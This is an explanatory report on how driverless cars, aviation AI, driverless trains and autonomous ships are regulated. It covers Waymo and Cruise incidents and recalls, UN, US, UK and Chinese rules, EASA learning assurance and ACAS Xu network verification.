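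Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal school bus passes since the start of the school year (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025 (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The inquiry is still open. Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

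In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the street and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that the requests piled up. A remote team that can handle scattered requests may fail when one event affects many cars at the same time.

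Stopped driverless cars can also obstruct emergency crews. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev. Delays like this rarely appear in federal data because companies have to report collisions, not obstructions. A death caused by such a delay could be missing from the data too.

Another recall in November 2026 concerned officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

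### How a shared fault differs from a bad driver

When Waymo's software mishandled the rule about school buses, every driverless car in the fleet had the fault, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the rule endangers only the people near one car.

Suppose 4,000 cars meet dark traffic lights on the same night. If each driver independently has a 1% chance of getting stuck, about 40 cars will block the road, and the number will almost always be between 20 and 60. Now suppose all the cars run the same software, with a 1% chance that it can't handle the situation. On 99 such nights out of 100, no car gets stuck, and on the other night all 4,000 do. The average is still 40, but a city can cope with 40 stalled cars much more easily than with 4,000.

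Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because cars meet slightly different conditions. But seven of the 13 freeway incidents in the spring happened on one day in one area. The confidence intervals for crash rates assume crashes happen independently, so they don't account for a new release that makes many cars fail in the same way. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, so a dangerous new version might barely change the average at first.

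Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can update many cars quickly. Waymo's school bus update reached more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than any driving school could retrain 3,000 people. This helps only if the company notices the fault and finds a fix that works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* lists nine collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between February and December 2024, while Waymo was discussing the problem with the regulator and improving the software.

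### Can a good average excuse a known fault?

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. Taking the whole fleet off the road for one fault could do harm. Waymo's figures imply that over the four million miles its cars drive each week, average human drivers would have about 12 more injury crashes than its cars do.

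A company can usually address a fault without withdrawing every car. Waymo could stop freeway trips and keep operating on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. Its good record on those streets is little evidence of whether the freeway trips were worth the risk to construction workers, who gain nothing from a passenger's faster journey. A good average safety record is a reason to keep the service running, but not to keep using it in conditions where it is known to fail, at least when the company can easily avoid them.

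School buses are a harder case because they use the same streets as the taxis. In November 2025 Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were carrying children, and Waymo declined. Human drivers would replace some of the missing taxis, so Waymo's refusal would be easier to defend if they passed stopped buses more often per mile than its taxis do. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall, but the recall filing doesn't give the rates.

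## How are driverless cars approved, monitored and stopped?

In most countries, a national authority decides whether a car may be sold. In the United States, the power to allow and stop driverless cars is split between a federal regulator and the states. Texas bars local governments from regulating driverless vehicles, so Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running.

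In Europe and Japan, a manufacturer needs approval before it sells a new type of vehicle. An authority checks an example against the regulations, and the approval covers every vehicle of the same design. In 2021, Japan approved a Honda that could drive itself in some conditions but needed a driver ready to take over. Honda had to supply a safety case, a hazard analysis, a description of the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to drive) and evidence that the backup hardware worked, according to Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*.

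In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards before selling them, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears later. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not how well software drives. A company can therefore put a driverless car with ordinary controls on the road without first showing a federal regulator that it can drive.

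Both systems predate cars whose behaviour changes every few weeks. Approval before sale assumes that the car on the road is still the one the authority examined. If an authority took three months to examine each release and a company produced one a month, passengers would always ride with software about three releases old, with any faults the company had since fixed. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, avoids some of this delay. Manufacturers must work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and go back to the authority only if it does. This is hard to work out when the update retrains a neural network.

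Self-certification lets a company release software without waiting for approval, but it assumes that the company can judge each release itself and that any remaining faults will be found before they hurt many people. Waymo introduced its school bus fault in one update and tried to fix it in another, and neither update needed federal approval.

### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations, known as WP.29, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and its reports from the road than on tests with strict pass marks. An authority following this approach assesses both the car and how the company finds and controls risks, so its assessment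 is still useful after the next update.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that the central requirement is for the system to be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than Waymo's, which compares its cars with the average driver. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and that drunk or distracted drivers cover 5% of the miles but have 25% of the crashes. The other drivers then have about 3.2 crashes per million miles. A driverless car with 3.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one.

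Manufacturers can choose how to apply the benchmark, as long as they explain their choice. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* mentions comparing the car with either a reference driver or a description of careful behaviour, and doesn't rank one above the other. A reference driver might take 1.2 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking, then slow by 7 metres per second every second. At 50 kilometres per hour, this driver stops in about 30 metres. If a child steps out 35 metres ahead, the driverless car must therefore stop in time too. If the child is only 20 metres away, the reference driver hits the child at about 44 kilometres per hour, and a driverless car that does the same matches the benchmark. A standard based on careful behaviour could also cover whether the car should have been going more slowly on a street full of children.

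The company must also run a safety management system, a set of processes for finding, reducing and tracking risk over the product's life. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check this system. Such an audit might have caught Uber's management failings before the Tempe crash, but a good process is only limited evidence that the product is safe.

Companies can combine simulation, track tests and driving on public roads in the safety case, but they have to show that their simulators are credible. For example, if a simulated car stops on a wet road in 30 metres and the real one needs 36, the simulator's wet-road results are weak evidence until engineers correct it. Assessors then run confirmatory tests to check the company's claims. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lets assessors choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. They may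 also run these tests in simulation, which would be a weaker check if they used the manufacturer's own simulator. If the car is in a collision during testing, the company has to find the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the company must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

After the car goes on sale, the company must monitor it and report certain events to the authorities. Some requirements cover behaviour that does not show up in crash statistics. Cars must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, and they need a way to detect and respond to instructions from police and other officials. The company may use remote staff to handle these instructions. The draft guidance gives an instruction not to overtake as an example. A Waymo car failed to obey such an instruction on a California freeway in November.

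The drafters left several subjects for later, including remote assistance in general and the thresholds for deciding when an update needs attention, even though frequent updates are one of the main reasons for regulating these cars differently. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for final drafts of the next amendments.

### Where the UN rules will apply

The two sets of rules belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. A car that Germany approves under it could be sold in Japan without Japan repeating the assessment. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and the regulation creates no approvals. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and a country that decides it can't must explain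 why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

Neither set of rules automatically allows a car on the road. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members object. That many objections seem unlikely, since France, Germany, Japan, Norway and the European Commission all welcomed the draft. Members can still decline to apply the Regulation, and national traffic law decides whether a car may drive with nobody at the wheel.

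The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they already require a safety management system and documents showing that the car is free of unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026.

The United States may find the Global Technical Regulation hard to adopt as it stands. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relies on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. Honest assessors can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing even if they would agree on whether a car stopped within 40 metres.

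NHTSA is planning its own standard. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests that let a manufacturer know for certain whether a vehicle passes. NHTSA aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Fixed tests are clearer and harder to dispute, but a company can train its software to pass them, and they can't cover every unusual situation, such as a handmade stop sign. The agency is also removing rules written for human drivers. In June 2026 it proposed no longer requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

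### Crash reports and recalls

Until that standard exists, NHTSA oversees driverless cars mostly after deployment. Since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the version in force since June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment. NHTSA has asked to renew the reporting scheme for three years in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information. Outside researchers get most of their data on individual crashes from these reports, but the order does not cover mileage or obstructions such as a blocked ambulance.

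If the reports point to a defect, NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall, but it must first give the company a chance to respond. Companies usually file a recall themselves before NHTSA orders one. A recall obliges the company to fix the defect but doesn't normally take the cars off the road in the meantime. In both of Waymo's freeway recalls, the company itself had restricted freeway driving before it filed.

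### What the states ask for

States decide who may operate on their roads, and they make very different demands. Ahsan and colleagues compared nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026, and sorted eight of the ten into three groups:

| Places | What a company needs before driving | When officials can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, North Carolina | Registration, insurance and its own declaration that the car meets the law | No specific grounds found |
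| Arizona, Washington | The same, plus a plan for dealing with police | Arizona can suspend a registration; no grounds found for Washington |
| California, Pennsylvania, Texas, District of Columbia | An authorisation or permit from a public agency | Varies, but includes unsafe operation in Texas |

Michigan falls between the first two groups, and Wyoming merely encourages companies to tell the state that they are coming.

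California has the most elaborate system. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. A company that carries passengers also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission. Each permit is tied to an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself, so a company may have to apply again to operate in new conditions. Texas asks for much less detail, and had no authorisation requirement before a law that took effect in September 2025. The District of Columbia still requires a human safety driver.

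More paperwork may not make cars safer, and Ahsan and colleagues didn't compare crash rates between the groups. The main practical advantage of a permit is that an official can change or withdraw it quickly. But permits require staff who can judge applications, and a small state may struggle to hire them.

### Should federal law override the states?

Two bills in Congress would create federal rules. One, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers driverless cars generally. It would require manufacturers to have a safety case, set up a national repository of safety data and stop states from setting their own rules on how automated driving systems are designed or perform. In June 2026 the House committee responsible for the bill still hadn't reached bipartisan agreement, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

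The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, covers driverless trucks. Only a House committee had passed it at the time of reporting, by 62 votes to 2. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. School buses and trucks carrying certain hazardous materials would need a person on board. Remote drivers would have to be in the United States and hold the right licence, and the time they spent monitoring a truck would count as driving, which is normally limited to 11 hours before a long rest. If this rule also covered staff who only give advice, it would affect Aurora's remote workers, who work 12-hour shifts.

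Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that the House postponed its vote until after the August recess. Congress then extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December 2026, according to Obando (2026) in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*. The extension gave Congress more time to settle the bill.

Supporters of pre-emption want a single federal standard. Don Burnette, who runs the driverless truck company Kodiak, argues in Transport Topics' *House Leaders Graves, Larsen Unveil 5-Year Highway Bill* that this would bring the technology's safety and economic benefits to more Americans. A truck driving from Phoenix to Atlanta passes through Arizona, Texas and Georgia, which are in three different groups in the table. A federal safety case would also require far more than Georgia does now.

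But Congress can set a federal minimum without stopping states from asking for more. Opponents can point out that if pre-emption began before the federal standard was ready, states would lose their powers for no immediate gain. Cities already have little say. San Francisco has taken its complaints about traffic jams on 4 July and cars stalled by a power cut to Washington (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Driverless trucks have also met public resistance and lawsuits (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

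Pre-emption also blurs the old division in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers, because a driverless car's driver is part of the vehicle. A state that bans such a car from freeways could be controlling the use of its roads, as states always have, or regulating how the software performs, which the SELF DRIVE Act would forbid. The argument for a common safety case is therefore stronger than the argument for ending the states' power to stop driverless cars, at least until a federal agency can act as quickly.

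### How California stopped Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The DMV received the full version on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars.

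Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show officials the full video, but poor internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings. Staff had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of pointing it out. The firm found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established a deliberate plan to mislead them. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and later a criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting that it had submitted a false report.

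Those sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more, because it never again carried passengers without a driver. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The case shows a weakness in any system that depends on company reports. The DMV could act quickly once it knew about the dragging, but the best evidence was on Cruise's computers. The new UN rules also rely heavily on information from manufacturers, so authorities need to be able to demand raw data and notice when something is missing.

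### The freeway order against Waymo

California acted faster against Waymo. On 11 November 2026, a day after a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, so Waymo can't run driverless tests on freeways either. The order lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

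The DMV narrowed Waymo's operational design domain, which let it respond to the fault without shutting down the whole service. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets. The DMV acted before anyone was hurt in a closed lane, but only after similar incidents in spring and autumn.

The order applied only in California, although Waymo's cars elsewhere could have the same fault. Waymo chose to stop freeway trips in its other cities. If a less cooperative company had refused, officials in a state without permits might have had to wait for NHTSA to act or go to court to keep its cars off the freeway.

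### Who is liable in Britain and China?

The UN rules leave it to national law to decide who pays when an approved car hits someone. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, asks regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and an injured person may have to prove negligence or a product defect. Proving a defect in a neural network can require expensive experts and data that only the company holds.

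Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised car drives, and the government can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. If someone in the car is ready to take over, the Act calls them the user-in-charge and generally protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and for driving properly once they have taken over after a request. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

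An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation. If a car injures a cyclist while driving itself, the car's insurer pays the cyclist, who doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or mislead them about safety, so conduct like Cruise's could lead to prosecution in Britain too.

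The Act requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, much like the UN benchmark. It became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and put the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

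China combines national control with local pilots. Ahsan and colleagues describe mandatory scenario tests, trials on closed tracks and public roads, and regulators' access to live data from the cars. That access would make it harder for a company to withhold details of a crash. They also report that outsiders find decisions opaque and that requirements differ between cities. In November 2023 four ministries set up a national pilot for approving highly automated cars, and in December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions with a driver ready to take over. China's representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

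Shenzhen's local rules, in force since August 2022, are among China's clearest on liability for crashes. If a car with a driver is at fault, the driver is liable. If a fully driverless car is at fault, its owner or manager pays, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The company running the service would usually pay for a crash caused by a driverless taxi, but for a privately owned driverless car, it could be a family who had no control over the software.

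## How do aviation, rail and shipping regulators treat AI?

Aviation regulators want evidence of safety before an aircraft carries passengers, whereas driverless taxi operators gather much of theirs while carrying them. On a large airliner, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can demonstrate this by testing, so regulators judge software mainly by how rigorously its makers developed it.

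Engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed. The worst outcome determines the function's development assurance level, from A to E (no effect on safety), and the level determines how much work the software needs. The table gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the usual software standard, and the kinds of machine learning that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will initially accept.

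| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Failures per flight hour, below | DO-178C objectives | What EASA will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | No machine learning |
| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | No machine learning |
| C | Major: much heavier workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Models trained on labelled data |
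| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 26 | Models trained on labelled or unlabelled data |

### Why the usual tests reveal little about a neural network

Suppose a conventional program lowers the landing gear only if the pilot has moved a lever and the aircraft is flying slower than 250 knots. At Level A, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. If no test reaches some part of the code, the engineers must add a test or explain why that part exists, which is a good way to find code that nobody intended.

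Coverage testing doesn't work on a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage. A network that had learned nothing useful would score 100% too. Engineers also train networks on powerful computers and then run them on small ones in the aircraft, where slight differences in the calculations can change the output.

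### What EASA wants instead

In a concept paper from March 2024, EASA sorts AI by how much authority it has. At Level 1, the AI helps a person who makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or isn't involved. These levels are separate from the letters in the table, so software that only advises a pilot is Level 1 even though bad advice could be dangerous during a landing.

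EASA's main new idea is learning assurance, which covers the data and training that replace hand-written code. It means taking planned steps to gain enough confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will cope with data it hasn't seen. One of EASA's example applications is a system that guides a landing using camera images. For a network that finds the runway in those images, the steps would be roughly as follows:

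1. The team defines the operating conditions, such as the runways, approach angles, weather and light.
2. It shows that its images cover those conditions and have correct labels, and sets some images aside for testing.
3. It trains the network, keeping records that link the finished version to its data and settings.
4. It measures the errors on the test images, estimates how much worse the network could be in service, and checks that camera noise doesn't upset it.
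5. It freezes the network, moves it to the aircraft's computer and shows that the move hasn't made it worse.
6. It tests the whole landing system against the original requirements.

The fourth step is especially difficult. Suppose the network misplaces the runway in 1% of 10,000 test images. If the images are independent of each other and typical of real approaches, a result called Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most

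0.01 + √(ln 20 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2%. Reducing the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million images. Even then, the team would have an error rate per image, which is a long way from one failure per 100,000 flight hours. Successive images from one approach also aren't independent. EASA gives the lack of accepted methods for meeting some of its objectives at the highest levels, along with limited operating experience, as its reason for excluding Levels A and B.

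EASA doesn't let engineers give part of a machine learning component a lower assurance level because another part backs it up, as they sometimes can in conventional designs. It also doesn't allow safety-related AI to keep learning in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) similarly recommends that early applications use fixed models, and suggests adding conventionally developed safety monitors to make the AI less critical.

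The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Its position would rule out most of Level 2. On the engineering side, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives little guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into conditions for the neural network. For example, a requirement to land in light rain doesn't specify how many raindrops on the lens the team's images should include.

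### How far the European rules have got

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal will apply them to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Public comments closed in March 2026, but EASA hadn't responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper, which covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning (where a model learns by trial and error).

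In the meantime, EASA writes special conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected this to produce the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. When EASA (2026) explained to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 how it approaches AI, it said companies were exploring AI to assist pilots and air traffic controllers, but it named no approved system. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* takes a similar approach for small aeroplanes, because the existing specifications don't adequately cover machine learning.

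### The American approach and the missing standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual projects rather than general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. For now, the FAA will consider only learned AI. The roadmap recommends beginning with functions where a failure would have minor consequences, and with lower-risk flying such as drones, experimental aircraft and cargo.

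Collins Aerospace tried this route with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. It is a Level D function because the pilot can ignore the advice and a poor altitude mostly wastes fuel. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, consider this proof that existing processes can certify new algorithms. It is a useful precedent for advice a pilot can safely ignore, but it offers little guidance on certifying a network that flies the aircraft.

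Manufacturers want one standard that both regulators accept, as they already accept DO-178C. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been working on one, named ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for Levels A and B.

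The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how a model is developed rather than how the finished model performs. It wants engineers to measure the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. The objection is reasonable, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. But the runway example suggests that measurement alone won't qualify a network for Level A either.

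### A collision-avoidance network in detail

The 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, show how much engineers can prove about a neural network. The original design looked up its advice in tables of more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft computer. The networks approximate those tables in less than three megabytes. Each network scores five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

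Katz and colleagues produced their proofs about these networks with a program called Reluplex. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Fixing which neurons output their sum and which output zero turns the network into a set of linear equations.

For example, suppose a toy network with one neuron has a score for "no turn needed" of 2 × max(0, 3 − *d*) − 1, where *d* is the distance in kilometres. For any distance from 1 to 2 kilometres, 3 − *d* is positive, so the neuron is on and the score is 5 − 2*d*, which is never below 1. This algebra covers every distance in the range, including those that no one would think to test.

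A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off, far too many to check. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the rule and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the rule.

For 42 of the networks, the proof shows that they never give the all-clear to an aircraft approaching from straight ahead. But it covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or faster. They would collide in less than a second, too late for a turn to help much. The program found an input where a network disagreed with the original table when checking another rule, and it ran out of time on a third.

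None of these results shows that a drone following the advice avoids collisions, because that depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft moves after each one. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined this full sequence and found situations in which the early prototype networks let the aircraft collide, even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew in a straight line.

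### What the Boeing 737 MAX adds

Aviation's process can also fail with conventional software. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved, called MCAS, followed rules written by Boeing's engineers rather than using AI, and it did what they had designed it to do.

MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. It used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew had probably never heard of it. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. MCAS was originally able to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated. Boeing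 raised this limit to 2.5 degrees during development, and some FAA staff assessing the aircraft didn't know about the change.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds. "Major" corresponds to Level C, which EASA's limit on machine learning allows, so the limit would not keep a neural network out of the aircraft if a company made the same mistake about it. Learning assurance wouldn't necessarily catch the mistake either, since a well-trained network can respond just as badly to a broken sensor. Regulators also need enough independent expertise to challenge a company's view of what happens when its AI is wrong.

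### Driverless trains and obstacles

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s without needing AI. Signalling keeps the trains apart, and fences, tunnels and platform doors keep most people off the track. But main lines have level crossings and long stretches where people, animals or fallen trees can get onto the rails. A driverless train may need to detect these obstacles, which involves using machine learning to recognise objects in images.

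Trains also need obstacle detection with a much longer range than cars do. A train travelling at 160 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared takes about 1.4 kilometres to stop. Through a camera with 2,000 rows of pixels covering a 10-degree view, a person at that distance is only about 15 pixels tall. On a bend, the person may be out of the camera's view entirely. A human driver often couldn't stop in time either, so it is unclear whether a regulator should compare the system with a human driver or require it to perform better.

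European Union law has no separate approval process for AI on trains. A railway making a significant safety-related change must assess the risks and have an independent body check the assessment. It can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk directly. If a technical failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths, the strictest design target is one failure in a billion operating hours, the same as for airliners. Obstacle detection has few established codes or similar systems to rely on, so railways are left to estimate the risk directly, which is the hardest of the three methods to apply to a neural network.

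The estimate may be easier than the target suggests, because a detection failure is harmful only when an obstacle is present. If a train meets an obstacle every 10,000 hours and the detector misses one in 100, a miss happens about once every million hours. But the railway would need evidence for both rates, and the detector might do worst in fog or darkness, when people are also hardest to see.

Rio Tinto's AutoHaul is the best-known driverless railway outside cities. It has carried iron ore through a remote part of Western Australia since 2018, using trains about 2.4 kilometres long. Staff supervise the trains from Perth, and cameras watch the level crossings. AutoHaul relies mainly on conventional train control, and few people live near the line, so it is weak evidence that AI obstacle detection would work on a busy passenger route. It has also had accidents, including one in May 2024 in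 which a driverless train hit stationary wagons and derailed, though nobody was hurt.

### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted an international code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July, but countries don't have to apply it. It requires these ships to be as safe as conventional ones, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*. The code is goal-based, meaning it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves designers some choice about how. It applies even to ships with crew on board, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on a late draft.

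Every ship still has a master, who remains responsible for it even when ashore (PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026)). This avoids a gap in responsibility, but a master ashore may depend on a data link and a few screens. If the link fails in a storm, the ship can't simply stop, because it would drift. The long-standing collision rules also require a lookout "by sight and hearing", which designers now have to achieve with cameras, microphones and software. Ship classification societies, which set and check technical standards, are starting to fill in the details, as in Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025).

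*Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian electric container ship, shows how gradual the change has been. It entered commercial service in 2022, carrying fertiliser on a short coastal route. Its owner designed it to sail without a crew, but started with one on board and planned to remove people in stages. The IMO similarly plans to gather experience over a period of time. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

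### Has the slower pace prevented harm?

Nobody can count the accidents that AI would have caused in aircraft where regulators didn't allow it, but the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu provides a small piece of evidence. The industry standard for the system, published in 2020, kept the lookup tables instead of replacing them with neural networks. The tables use more computer memory, but early versions of the networks allowed collisions in simulation. A manufacturer might have found and fixed those faults before putting the networks into service, but waiting had very little downside in this case.

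Airliners crash so rarely that AI has few accidents left to prevent, but small aircraft and helicopters crash far more often, so delaying AI there could do much more harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if companies have to satisfy Europe and the United States separately, they may delay or abandon AI that would help helicopter crews avoid obstacles or find casualties. Bezzecchi and colleagues work for companies that would benefit from easier approval, but the concern is plausible.

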